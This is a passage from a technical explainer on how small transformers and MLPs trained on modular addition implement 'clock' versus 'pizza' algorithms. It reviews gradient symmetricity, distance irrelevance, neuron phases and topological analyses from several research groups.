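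In two-layer ReLU networks trained on addition modulo 23, He and colleagues found the same doubled phases. They then tested which part of ReLU the networks need, since ReLU(z) is the sum of z/2 and |z|/2. When they replaced ReLU with |z| after training, accuracy stayed at 100%. When they replaced it with z, accuracy fell to 4.1%, about the rate of random guessing among 23 answers. The networks therefore need the absolute value, as the pizza algorithm does.

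*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) covers a more general arrangement, in which a neuron has one phase for a and another for b, and its output phase is their sum. The paper proves that such a network gives the right answer with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows. If the two phases vary independently, adding up the neurons also averages over the distance between a and b. The factor |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| then disappears from the logits, even though every neuron still only adds a wave in a to a wave in b.

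### Pizza networks with clock-like logits

Yip and colleagues found that the clock's formula, cos(w_k(a + b − c)), fitted the logits of their main network better than the pizza's formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. This was puzzling because the network has constant attention and cannot multiply there. When they counted only the contribution of the |z|/2 part of ReLU, the pizza's formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for the clock's.

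The difference comes from a second, weaker wave in each neuron's input. Across the 151 networks, about 84% of neurons had their second-largest component at twice their main frequency, with a phase of about 2φ + π. The z/2 part of ReLU passes this wave on, and summing over the neurons adds a positive multiple of −cos(w_k(a − b)) cos(w_k(a + b − c)) to the logits, which is the formula of the accompanying pizza. This term raises the right answer's logit where the main circle is weak and lowers it where the main circle is strong, which removes much of the dependence on a − b.

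The accompanying circles thus affected the logits here more than they affected the accuracy of Model A. Weight decay may be the reason. Zhong and colleagues trained with a weight decay of 2 and Yip and colleagues with 0.01, so if weight decay shrinks the accompanying circles, more of them should remain in Yip and colleagues' networks.

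## The case for two algorithms: the tests of Zhong et al.

The clock multiplies coordinates of the two input embeddings, while the pizza only adds the embeddings. Because it adds them, the pizza's logits keep the factor |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|, and the same small change to either embedding has the same effect on a logit. Zhong and colleagues based their case on these two consequences, which they tested first in Models A and B and then in many networks with designs between those two models.

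### What the circles can show

The embeddings alone cannot separate the two algorithms, because both need circles and both models have them. Circles are still useful for setting aside networks that use neither algorithm, and Zhong and colleagues defined their circularity score for that purpose. Let v_j be the coordinate of the number j along one principal component. The component's score is

max over k of 2 |Σ_j v_j e^(2πijk/p)|² / (p Σ_j v_j²)

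where the i in the exponent is the imaginary unit. This is the share of the component's squared length that the best-fitting single wave accounts for. A pure cosine wave scores 1, and a network's circularity is the average over its first four components.

The score treats each component separately, so it does not check whether two components have the same frequency, as they must to form a circle. For Models A and B, the plots show that they do, since each successive pair of components arranges the 59 numbers in a circle.

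### Isolating one circle at a time

A trained network adds up the contributions of several circles, and the sum can hide how each one works. Zhong and colleagues therefore used a method they call circle isolation. They kept only one pair of principal components of the embedding matrix, such as the first and second or the third and fourth, and left all other weights unchanged. The inputs then lie on a single circle, and the logits show what the network does with it.

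With one circle, Model A answers 32.8% of the 3,481 pairs correctly. For certain values of a − b, it gets all 59 pairs wrong.

The pizza formula shows why the difference between a and b matters. At p = 59 the strongest wrong answer on a circle scores 0.994 times as much as the right one, so the gap is about 0.0057 times the midpoint's distance from the centre. At frequency 17 the gap is 0.0057 when a = b, but only 0.00015 when a and b differ by 26. The exact formula would still get every pair right, but a real network has small errors elsewhere, and these swap the top two answers first where the gap is smallest.

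With three circles, Model A's accuracy rises to 91.4%, leaving about 300 pairs wrong. If the circles have equal weight, the pizza formula gives the right answer a total score of 3 when a = b but only 0.90 when a and b differ by 26 or 33. The clock formula gives the right answer a total score of 3 for every pair.

Model B behaves as the clock formula predicts. Its accuracy on an isolated circle does not vary with a − b, and with three circles it answers every pair correctly. This is good evidence that no value of a − b is especially hard for Model B, but weaker evidence that it multiplies its inputs, because a network could add them and remove the pizza's factor in a later layer.

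In an exact clock, the correct answer has the same score for every pair, but after isolation Model B's correct logits unexpectedly vary with the sum a + b. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that Model B still adds the angles almost exactly, so all pairs with the same sum arrive at the same point, but that the final step, which turns that point into scores, works less well with only one circle. The errors in that step would then depend only on the sum.

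### How well each formula fits the logits

Zhong and colleagues also used circle isolation to compare the formulas directly with the network. For each of Model A's three main circles, they measured how much of the variance in all 205,379 logits of the altered network each formula explains. They first rescaled the logits and the formula's values to mean 0 and variance 1, so that differences in mean and scale would not affect the comparison.

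| Circle in Model A | Frequency | Variance explained by the clock formula | Variance explained by the pizza formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| Second | 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| Third | 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The pizza formula explains more than 99% of the variance on every circle. Its only adjustable parameter is the frequency, which comes from the embeddings, so the fit is hard to attribute to flexibility.

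The clock formula can reach 75% even when it is the wrong formula because the two formulas are very similar. They differ only by the factor |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|, which is never negative. Over all pairs, this factor averages 2/π, or 0.637, and its square averages 1/2. The correlation between the two formulas is therefore 0.637/√0.5 = 0.90, and its square is 0.81. *Grokking Can Be Steered* confirms this figure with artificial tables of logits, where the clock's waves explain 0.81 of the variance in a pure pizza table and vice versa.

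So the clock formula should explain about 81% of the variance in an exact pizza, and the relevant difference in the table is between 99% and 81%. Model A is somewhat below 81%, which would happen if its logits dropped with distance slightly more steeply than the formula predicts.

Zhong and colleagues give these figures only for Model A. The figures are direct evidence that Model A's circles follow the pizza formula, but the label for Model B depends on the other tests and on the model's resemblance to the network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered.

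The figures also describe single circles rather than the whole network's output. In the constant-attention network of Yip and colleagues, partner circles made the complete logits fit the clock formula better. Isolating a circle removes its partners, which makes the factor on the main circle easier to see.

### Gradient symmetricity

The next test compares a logit's gradients with respect to E_a and E_b. Each gradient has 128 entries, one for each coordinate of the embedding.

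If a network treats its two inputs alike, the gradient with respect to E_a on the pair (a, b) equals the gradient with respect to E_b on the pair (b, a). On a single pair, the two gradients can still point in different directions, even though a + b = b + a and the network adds well.

For the clock we can calculate these directions. Write (x_a, y_a) for the coordinates of a on a circle, and likewise for b and c. The clock's logit is

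Q_abc = (x_a x_b − y_a y_b) x_c + (x_a y_b + y_a x_b) y_c

Differentiating with respect to the coordinates of a gives

∂Q/∂x_a = x_b x_c + y_b y_c = cos(w_k(c − b))

∂Q/∂y_a = x_b y_c − y_b x_c = sin(w_k(c − b))

The gradient with respect to E_a is therefore an arrow of length 1 at angle w_k(c − b). By the same calculation, the gradient with respect to E_b is an arrow of length 1 at angle w_k(c − a). The angle between the arrows is w_k(a − b), and their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions agree, is

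cos(w_k(a − b))

The similarity does not depend on the candidate c. On a 12-hour clock, the similarity for 10 + 3 is cos(210°) = −0.866, so the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions. For two equal numbers it is 1. Every difference is equally common among the pairs, and the cosine sums to zero over a full turn, so the average over all pairs is 0. With several circles of fixed weight, the similarity is a weighted average of such cosines, so its average over all pairs is also 0.

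The pizza algorithm's logits depend on the embeddings only through the sum E_a + E_b, so a small change to E_a has the same effect as the same change to E_b. The gradients with respect to E_a and E_b are therefore equal, and their similarity is 1 for every input pair. This holds for any network that adds the embeddings before doing anything else with them, even if its later layers remove the factor that depends on a − b.

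Zhong and colleagues turned this contrast into a score called gradient symmetricity:

s_g = (1/|S|) Σ sim(∂Q_abc/∂E_a, ∂Q_abc/∂E_b)

Here sim is the cosine similarity, and the sum runs over a set S of triples (a, b, c). To save computing time, Zhong et al. used 100 triples drawn at random from the 205,379. The score can range from −1 to 1.

Model A scores 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. Model A's score is close to the pizza algorithm's ideal value of 100%, even though Model A does not depend on the sum alone. Its skip connection adds the vector for b a second time, which adds a term to the gradient with respect to E_b. The high score means this term hardly changes the gradient's direction.

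Model B's score of 0.33 is far below 1, so Model B does more than add its embeddings. But an exact clock would ideally score 0, and the small sample doesn't explain the difference. For a clock with one circle, the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.71, so an average over 100 triples should typically fall within about 0.07 of 0, and closer with more circles. The test is therefore better evidence that Model B is not a pizza than that it is a clock.

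### Distance irrelevance

The second score uses the correct logits, which Zhong and colleagues plotted on a grid with a row for each difference a − b and a column for each sum a + b. In Model A, the values are roughly constant within each row but differ between rows. Model B's grid does not show this pattern.

Zhong et al. look only at correct answers because these isolate the factor that differs between the two formulas. When c = a + b, cos(w_k(a + b − c)) equals 1, so the clock formula gives a constant and the pizza formula gives |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|.

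Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct logits vary within the rows, compared with how much they vary overall. Writing L_{i,j} for the correct logit on the inputs i and j,

q = [(1/p) Σ_d std(L_{i,i+d} over all i)] / std(L_{i,j} over all i and j)

where std is the standard deviation. The numerator takes the 59 pairs with a given difference d, finds the spread of their correct logits, and averages this over all differences. If the difference determines the correct logit completely, there is no spread within a row and q is 0. If knowing the difference does not help to predict the correct logit, the spread within a row is as large as the overall spread and q is about 1.

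An exact pizza has q = 0, whether it has one circle or several, since a sum of functions of a − b is still a function of a − b. For an exact clock, q is undefined, because the correct logits are all equal, so both standard deviations are 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. A real clock network has a q value only because its logits contain some error. If the errors vary with the sum, as they do in Model B after circle isolation, or at random, q is near 1.

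A high value therefore shows only that the correct logits do not depend on a − b, since a table of random numbers would also score about 0.99.

Model A has a distance irrelevance q of 0.17 and Model B 0.85. The difference can account for at most 1 − q² of the variance, which is 97% for Model A and 28% for Model B. Part of Model A's remaining spread probably comes from its approximate doubling of the midpoint's angle, which is slightly more accurate in some directions than in others.

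| Score | Exact pizza | Model A | Exact clock | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 1 | 0.9937 | 0 | 0.3336 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | Undefined; near 1 with small errors unrelated to a − b | 0.85 |

*Grokking Can Be Steered* applied distance irrelevance to other networks, trained at p = 31 with many optimizers. These networks have two ReLU layers and no attention, and receive their inputs side by side. All had a distance irrelevance above 0.97, and the paper concludes that none of them uses the Pizza algorithm.

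The paper supports this with a sharper version of the variance test, which first fits the clock's waves to the logits, then adds the pizza's waves and measures how much the fit improves. This avoids the problem of overlap between the two formulas, which makes the 75% for Model A hard to interpret. The explained variance rises by 0.19 for an artificial pizza table, but by at most 0.0012 for the networks tested this way.

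### Which score decides

The two scores can disagree. A network with constant attention has nearly symmetric gradients by design, but its distance irrelevance could still be high if its partner circles cancel most of the dependence on a − b, as in the network of Yip and colleagues.

For such cases, Zhong and colleagues treat distance irrelevance as the deciding score for the pizza algorithm, because logits that depend on the distance between the inputs are strong evidence of it. They use gradient symmetricity to rule out the clock algorithm, since multiplying the inputs makes the gradients asymmetric.

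Symmetric gradients exclude an exact clock but do not establish a pizza, because any network that starts by adding the two embeddings and then uses only their sum has symmetric gradients. Low distance irrelevance is more specific to the pizza. Symmetric combinations of the two numbers' coordinates always contain the factor that depends on a − b, so a network whose output contains this factor has probably built its answer from them. Across all of Zhong et al.'s main experiments, the networks with low distance irrelevance almost always had a gradient symmetricity close to 1.

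The two scores identify a clock only by elimination. A network with circular embeddings counts as a clock if its gradients are asymmetric and its logits do not depend on a − b, because the clock is the known procedure with these properties. The classification would be wrong if the network used an unknown procedure that also has them.

### Varying the attention rate and the width

Two networks could differ by chance, so Zhong and colleagues trained many more. In the first experiment they kept the width at 128 and drew the attention rate at random between 0 and 1. In the second they also drew the width at random from 32 to 512, evenly on a logarithmic scale. The third used transformers with two to four layers and width 128. The whole project took 226 GPU-days.

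Most networks with circular embeddings had either low distance irrelevance, which indicates a pizza, or low gradient symmetricity, which Zhong and colleagues took to indicate a clock. At width 128, low attention rates gave pizzas and high rates gave clocks, with a clear transition in between.

They located the transition with logistic regression, which finds the line that best separates two classes of points. They sorted the runs in two ways, by whether gradient symmetricity was above 98% and by whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6. The boundary between pizzas and clocks was almost a straight line when plotted by attention rate and width. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become clocks.

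Zhong and colleagues explain this as a competition between attention and the linear layers. At a high attention rate, attention has more influence and can supply the multiplication. At a low rate, the linear layers dominate and the network adds instead. Widening the network strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention, because an attention weight remains a single number no matter how long the vectors are.

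The design of the networks gives this some substance. A network of width d has 4d ReLU neurons, so the number of neurons grows from 128 at width 32 to 2,048 at width 512. The number of attention heads stays at four, so each input still gets only four attention weights. But the experiment changed the size of the embeddings, the heads and the ReLU layer together, and it cannot show which of these moves the boundary. (Zhong and colleagues found their full-attention pizza by extending this line to width 1,024.)

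This is stronger evidence than the comparison of Models A and B, because it connects the scores to a setting that the researchers controlled. However, some of the pattern follows from the design. At an attention rate of 0 the network can only add, so its gradients are almost bound to be symmetric and its score is weak evidence of what it learned. The networks just below the boundary are more informative, because their attention could vary at least partly with the inputs and they still had the pizza's scores after training.

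The pattern also appeared when Zhong and colleagues replaced ReLU with GeLU, a smoother version of the same function, and when they gave the first and second numbers separate embeddings. In one network with separate embeddings, the two sets formed similar circles, but one was rotated relative to the other. The correct logits still depended on a − b, but they peaked at a different value of a − b because the points for two equal numbers no longer coincided.

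### Networks between the two

*The Clock and the Pizza* calls the transitions sharp in its introduction but describes a continuous change in its results, from which Zhong and colleagues infer that some networks lie between the two algorithms. They suggest that such a network could use some of its circles as clocks and others as pizzas. This is possible because each circle can run its own procedure before the network adds up the scores.

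A hybrid of this kind would have intermediate gradient symmetricity. Suppose the pizza circles account for a share s of the squared length of both gradients and the clock circles for the rest. The two gradients agree on the pizza circles, which contributes s to the similarity, and the clock circles contribute 0 on average, so the network's score is s. Model B's 33% would therefore fit a network in which pizza-like circles account for about a third of the squared length of the gradients. Other departures from an exact clock could produce the same score, so the score alone cannot establish that Model B is a hybrid.

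A network can also move from one pattern to the other during training. Zhong and colleagues isolated the principal components of a network with ordinary attention at several stages of training. Early on, its correct logits had a pizza-like pattern, which gradually disappeared. A plausible reason is that the network can add from the start, whereas multiplication requires the attention weights and values to develop matching waves.

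### Networks without attention

If attention supplies the multiplication, networks with no attention layer should not be clocks. Zhong and colleagues trained several such networks with width 256. Those that add the two embeddings before the first ReLU layer were pizza-like, and a second ReLU layer made them more so, lowering distance irrelevance and raising circularity. Passing each embedding through a linear map before adding gave nearly the same results as adding first.

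The exception was a network that receives the two embeddings side by side, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call MLP-Concat. It had very high distance irrelevance and was less likely to have circular embeddings. To test whether this was because the network can treat its two inputs differently, Zhong and colleagues trained a network that had separate embeddings for the first and second number but still added them. It behaved like the ordinary adding network.

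The result therefore depends on whether the network adds the embeddings before its first neurons. This is a problem for the argument by elimination, because the side-by-side network has no attention to multiply with and still lacks the pizza's dependence on a − b. When Zhong and colleagues isolated the circles of one such network, its correct logits resembled the clock's pattern but did not match it. They called the contrast with the adding networks surprising and left the side-by-side models to future work.

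## The case for one algorithm: neuron phases and the shape of representations

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues explain Model A, Model B and the side-by-side network by one property of their first-layer neurons, the phases of each neuron's response to a and to b. They argue that the networks labelled clock and pizza both feed the ReLU layer a sum of two embeddings, as the pizza algorithm does. In their view, the clock circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

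The argument starts from a model of single neurons that McCracken and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues presented their analysis of whole groups of neurons at ICLR 2026. Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

### Simple neurons

McCracken and colleagues call a neuron simple if its pre-activation is one wave in a plus one wave in b, both at the same frequency:

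N(a, b) = cos(w_k a + φ_L) + cos(w_k b + φ_R)

The phases φ_L and φ_R shift the two waves and so determine which pair (a, b) produces the largest value. The neuron peaks where a = b if the phases are equal, and some distance from that diagonal if they differ. Its output weights form a third wave, in c, with phase φ_L + φ_R. When the phases are equal, this is the doubled phase that Yip and colleagues found in their constant-attention networks.

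The formula contains no product of a and b. McCracken and colleagues fitted neurons in transformers that varied in number of layers, learning rate and weight decay (12 settings). A sum of this kind gave the best fit throughout the first layer. Fitting neurons in later layers also required products.

Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, had fitted first-layer neurons with polynomials that contain products. The cut-off helps reconcile the two results, because it creates products in a simple neuron's output even though its input has none.

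The identity that turned the sum of two embeddings into a product also works for a single neuron:

N(a, b) = 2 cos(w_k(a − b)/2 + (φ_L − φ_R)/2) · cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + (φ_L + φ_R)/2)

The first factor depends on the difference between the inputs, and the difference between the phases shifts it. If every neuron has equal phases, they all share the pizza's factor cos(w_k(a − b)/2) and are nearly inactive when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. Unequal phases avoid this. A neuron with phases of 0 and 180 degrees, for example, computes cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b), which is zero when a = b and can be largest for opposite pairs.

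### Discs and tori

One neuron gives only a partial view of a circle, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues study all the neurons of one frequency together. They group neurons by strongest frequency, which they find by applying a two-dimensional Fourier transform to each neuron's 59 × 59 table of pre-activations.

In a group of m neurons, each pair (a, b) becomes a point with m coordinates, one per neuron. The 3,481 pairs form a cloud of points, and the shape of this cloud shows what information about a and b the group receives. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that if the neurons are simple, the cloud fits in two or four dimensions, even if the group has a hundred neurons.

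To see why, write θ_a for w_k a and expand each cosine with the identity for the cosine of a sum. If neuron i has the same phase φ_i for both inputs, its value is

(cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ_i − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ_i

The two brackets depend only on the pair, and cos φ_i and sin φ_i depend only on the neuron. The table of 3,481 rows and m columns is therefore the product of a matrix with two columns and a matrix with two rows, so its rank is at most 2. The rank is exactly 2 when at least two neurons have phases that are neither equal nor half a turn apart, which happens with probability 1 if training spreads the phases over a continuous range.

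For 10 + 3 on the 12-hour clock, the two bracketed terms are 0.5 and 0.134. A neuron with phase 0 receives 0.5, one with phase 90 degrees receives −0.134, and one with phase 60 degrees receives 0.25 − 0.116 = 0.134. The bracketed terms are the coordinates of E_a + E_b, the vector sum used in the pizza algorithm. Across all pairs (a, b), these points fill a disc.

If the phases vary independently, the expansion has four terms instead of two. The coordinates of a pair are then

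(cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b, sin θ_b)

and the rank is 4. (This takes at least four neurons, although the theorem asks for only two.) The first two coordinates place a on one circle and the last two place b on another. Two angles that vary independently trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Every point on it is at the same distance from the centre, √2, so there are no weak pairs.

Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth projects the torus onto the disc. This projection loses information because (a, b) and (b, a) land on the same point, and pairs of nearly opposite numbers land near the centre whatever their sum is.

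| Shape | Coordinates of a pair | Rank | Distinct points for the 3,481 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus | cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b, sin θ_b | 4 | 3,481 |
| Disc (pizza) | cos θ_a + cos θ_b, sin θ_a + sin θ_b | 2 | 1,770 |
| Circle (clock) | cos(θ_a + θ_b), sin(θ_a + θ_b) | 2 | 59 |

The theorem doesn't cover the intermediate case where φ_R always equals φ_L plus a fixed nonzero angle. The phases then differ, but the rank is still 2, and the shape is a disc formed by rotating one circle before adding it to the other. Something like this probably happened in Zhong and colleagues' network with separate embeddings for the two numbers.

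Trained phases are also never exactly equal, so we need to know how much of a group's variance lies outside the disc's plane. For a simple neuron whose phases differ by δ, that share is sin²(δ/2). It is 1% when the phases differ by about 11 degrees, which is less than two steps on a circle of 59 numbers. When the phases are independent, the share averages one half, and each of the four dimensions carries a quarter of the variance.

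### Why simple neurons exclude the clock's circle

A clock would pass the point at angle w_k(a + b) to the ReLU layer, so its neurons would receive cos(w_k(a + b) + φ). Any weighted sum of simple neurons' pre-activations has the form f(a) + g(b), which cannot equal this cosine. The clock's circle therefore cannot appear in the pre-activations of a group of simple neurons, whatever their phases.

The simple neuron model therefore rules out the clock by itself, and the theorem about phases only determines which of the other two shapes appears. The model is an empirical claim, and one counterexample in the first layer would reopen the question for that network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves report a few first-layer neurons in Attention 1.0 that combine the simple form with a wave in a + b.

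Pre-activations are the right place to measure because they are weighted sums of the outputs of the attention layer and its skip connection. If attention had produced the clock's circle and the neurons used it, the circle would show up in their pre-activations.

The network must still compute the clock's waves somewhere, since the logits depend on a + b. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a 2025 conference abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, places them after the first layer. According to the abstract, both transformer designs have "pizza" neurons in the first layer and "clock" products in later layers and in the logits, so on this account the labels describe two stages of one computation.

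### The published clock and pizza networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested their prediction on the two trained networks that Zhong's group had published, which are very probably Models A and B. The frequency group they plot from the pizza network has frequency 17, which matches Model A's first circle. They also trained an MLP-Add and an MLP-Concat network for comparison, then applied principal component analysis to the pre-activations of one frequency group from each of the four networks.

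| Network | Frequency of the group | Variance explained | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Add | 27 | More than 99% by two components | Disc |
| Pizza | 17 | More than 99% by two components | Disc |
| Clock | 21 | More than 99% by two components | Disc |
| MLP-Concat | 22 | About 25% by each of four components | Torus |

The plots rule out a clock. In an exact clock, all 59 pairs with the same sum would share one point on the circumference, but the points from the clock network spread over the inside of a disc, as they do in the pizza network. The variance alone does not rule out a clock, because a clock's circle also fits in two dimensions.

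The disc was expected in the pizza network, whose attention is constant, and in MLP-Add, which has no attention. Its appearance in the clock network, whose attention could have performed multiplication, was unexpected and is the most direct evidence against the label that Zhong and colleagues gave that network.

The disc at frequency 21 is also evidence about only one of the network's circles, so the network could still use a clock at another frequency. Zhong and colleagues allow for networks that use some circles as clocks and others as pizzas, and the attention in Nanda and colleagues' main network multiplied at only two of five frequencies.

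Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also measured the same groups' activity after the cut-off, adding up the outputs of all neurons in a group for each pair of inputs. This total, which the network never computes, shows which pairs excite the group most. To compare groups of different frequencies, they relabelled the inputs so that neighbours on the circle became neighbouring numbers. At frequency 17, this means reading the table in steps of 7.

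In the pizza, clock and MLP-Add networks, the total is largest along the diagonal a = b and falls off smoothly on both sides. The simple neuron model predicts this. If each neuron has the same phase for a and b, and these phases are spread evenly around the circle, the average output is (2/π)|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|, which has the same cosine factor as the pizza algorithm. If the two phases are independent, the average is the same for every pair, as is nearly the case for the total in MLP-Concat.

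The diagonal pattern also rules out a large fixed angle between the two phases, because such an angle would have moved the peak to another value of a − b.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer from this pattern that the clock network's logits also depend systematically on a − b, because the weights from neurons to logits are the same for every input. This inference is less certain than the measurement, because the output weights can combine circles so that their dependence on a − b largely cancels. This happened in Yip and colleagues' network, and Model B's distance irrelevance of 0.85 suggests that something similar happens there too.

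### Where the neurons peak in 703 networks

To test whether equal phases are typical, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained many networks with one hidden layer, using different random seeds and four designs: Attention 0.0, Attention 1.0, MLP-Add and MLP-Concat. The main text gives 703 networks in total, but the appendices give 703 for each design.

For every neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) with the largest activation, which reveals the two phases in a simple neuron. Because activations are noisy, they also computed a centre of mass, an average over all pairs that gives more weight to larger activations. They call the collected positions of all neurons the phase alignment distribution of a design.

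By contrast, a clock neuron's value depends only on a + b, so all 59 pairs with the best sum would tie for the largest value. Noise would determine which pair is recorded as the peak, so the peaks would scatter away from the diagonal.

The peaks of MLP-Add, Attention 0.0 and Attention 1.0 are strongly concentrated around a = b, while those of MLP-Concat spread widely. The neurons in MLP-Add receive only E_a + E_b, so their two phases must be equal. The constant attention of Attention 0.0 also adds the embeddings, but the skip connection adds the vector for b again, which lets the phases differ a little. Only Attention 1.0 and MLP-Concat allow the phases to differ substantially, yet the peaks of Attention 1.0 still mostly lie near the diagonal.

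Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the designs using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples. It compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets, counting samples as less similar the further apart they are. The distance between identical distributions is zero. The team applied it to the peak positions and to each peak's shortest distance from the line a = b, counted in steps on the 59 × 59 grid with opposite edges joined.

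| Designs compared | Peak position, largest activation | Peak position, centre of mass | Distance from a = b, largest activation | Distance from a = b, centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 0.0 and Attention 1.0 | 0.0338 | 0.0210 | 0.0705 | 0.0520 |
| MLP-Add and Attention 0.0 | 0.0968 | 0.0583 | 0.3032 | 0.7727 |
| MLP-Add and Attention 1.0 | 0.1239 | 0.0689 | 0.3888 | 0.7517 |
| Attention 1.0 and MLP-Concat | 0.1723 | 0.1947 | 0.5695 | 0.6391 |
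| Attention 0.0 and MLP-Concat | 0.1987 | 0.2126 | 0.6323 | 0.7022 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.2889 | 0.2614 | 0.9508 | 0.9148 |

(These are the values in the paper's tables. The caption of its plot of the peak positions gives 0.0237 and 0.0181 for the two attention designs, where the table has 0.0338 and 0.0210. Either version makes them the closest pair.)

The two attention designs are closer to each other than to either of the others in every column. This strongly supports Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' case, because Zhong and colleagues placed the main contrast between these two designs.

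The designs are not identical, however. The permutation tests shuffle samples between the two sets to see how large a distance would arise by chance, and they give p-values below 0.01 for every comparison, including Attention 0.0 against Attention 1.0. The tests seem to treat neurons from the same network as independent samples, which probably makes the p-values too small. The direction of the difference is still informative, because Attention 1.0 is consistently closer to MLP-Concat than Attention 0.0 is, as we would expect if trainable attention moved some neurons off the diagonal.

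The last column also weakens the claim that both attention designs are very similar to MLP-Add, because by that measure they are further from MLP-Add than from MLP-Concat. Every MLP-Add neuron lies exactly on the diagonal, so even a small spread in the other designs may produce a large distance.

These networks were trained differently from the ones in *The Clock and the Pizza*, which limits how directly the two sets can be compared. Zhong and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2 and 512 neurons. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of the pairs in batches of 59, with a weight penalty between 0.000001 and 0.0001. They list 1,024 neurons per layer as the general setting and 512 for the networks used to measure distances from the diagonal.

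The number of neurons could matter because Zhong and colleagues' wider networks became clocks only at a higher attention rate. If extra neurons alone have this effect, a study with 1,024 neurons might miss clocks that appear in narrower networks. But the clock network from Zhong's group also had a disc, and the simple form fitted first-layer neurons in every setting McCracken and colleagues searched.

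### Counting holes in the representations

The phases describe only the first layer. For networks with two or three hidden layers, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used topology, the study of properties that survive when a shape is stretched or bent. They described each cloud of points by its Betti numbers, which count its separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollow spaces.

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Hollow spaces |
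|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A finite set of points has no loops in the strict sense, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used persistent homology. This method joins points that lie within a certain distance of each other, increases the distance step by step, and counts the holes that last over a wide range of distances. The researchers applied it to the 3,481 points of each frequency group at each layer and to the logits, with 100 random seeds for each design and depth.

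In the first layer, the groups in MLP-Add, Attention 0.0 and Attention 1.0 mostly formed discs, and those in MLP-Concat formed tori. From the second layer on, the first three designs had either discs or circles, while MLP-Concat went directly from the torus to the circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues consider this more efficient because a torus, unlike a disc, already contains the loops needed for a circle.

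Some groups still looked like discs at the logits, where the answer should lie on a circle. Every such case that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked by hand was a ring with a hole too small for the method to detect. The hole can be this small because the pizza formula puts pairs of nearly opposite numbers almost at the centre.

Attention 0.0 and Attention 1.0 had nearly the same counts at every depth, except that Attention 1.0 had fewer discs in the later stages. In *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues conclude from matching shapes like these that clock and pizza circuits are equivalent representations.

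Betti numbers are coarse evidence for that conclusion, because a filled ellipse or a crumpled sheet has the same Betti numbers as a disc. If attention added a weak product of a and b to the neurons' inputs, the disc would bend slightly but its Betti numbers would stay the same. The topological study therefore shows that few first-layer groups in Attention 1.0 are pure clocks, which would have one loop, but it cannot measure partial multiplication. The principal components and the peak positions are more sensitive to partial multiplication.

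### One map from the torus to the circle

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues combine these results in a hypothesis about all four designs. Before a network does anything with its inputs, the embeddings of a and b together form a torus, and the answers form a circle. Modular addition is the map

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃)

which takes the coordinates of the two points to the cosine and sine of the summed angle. On this view the networks all approximate the same map and differ only in the shapes they pass through. MLP-Concat keeps the torus in its first layer, and the other three designs flatten it into a disc first. McCracken and colleagues describe the shared procedure at a higher level as an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, in which each frequency narrows down the answer.

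The formula for the map consists of the two identities that define the clock algorithm, so an exact clock would also follow the map, going from the torus to the circle inside the attention layer. The shared map is therefore no evidence against the clock. The case for one algorithm depends on how little of the multiplication the attention layer has done before the first neurons receive their input.

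## Whether attention multiplies the two inputs before the MLP

Both groups agree that the logits depend on a + b, so some nonlinear part of the network has to multiply waves in a by waves in b. They disagree about which part does this when attention is trainable. According to Zhong and colleagues, attention multiplies the waves, and the ReLU MLP receives the point at angle w_k(a + b). According to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, attention mostly adds, and the MLP does nearly all the multiplying.

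### What each account predicts

Model B gives its answer at the position of b. Write x_a and x_b for the vectors of the two numbers, A_j for the weight that head j gives to a, and W_j for the head's linear map. The vector that reaches the MLP is then

y = x_b + Σ_j W_j [A_j x_a + (1 − A_j) x_b]

If A_j hardly changes from one pair to the next, y is the sum of a vector that depends only on a and one that depends only on b, so every neuron receives an input f(a) + g(b). If A_j varies with a and b, y also contains products of terms in a and terms in b.

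A table of one neuron's inputs, with a row for each a and a column for each b, distinguishes the two cases. The row and column averages give the best approximation of the form f(a) + g(b). Subtracting this approximation from the table leaves what statisticians call the interaction, the part that no sum of a function of a and a function of b can produce.

| | Clock neuron | Simple neuron |
|---|---|---|
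| Input | cos(w_k(a + b) + φ) | cos(w_k a + φ_L) + cos(w_k b + φ_R) |
| Average of each row and column | 0 | A wave in a or in b |
| Share of variance in the interaction | 100% | 0% |

A real neuron can lie anywhere between these two.

In Zhong and colleagues' equations for their transformers, y also bypasses the neurons through a skip connection, which adds it to the MLP's output just before the unembedding. Attention could therefore send products to the logits without any neuron responding to them. This route was not enough in Nanda and colleagues' main network, which did worse than chance once they removed ten directions from the neurons' output. For Model B, measurements of pre-activations cannot rule out this route.

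### Neuron fits by layer

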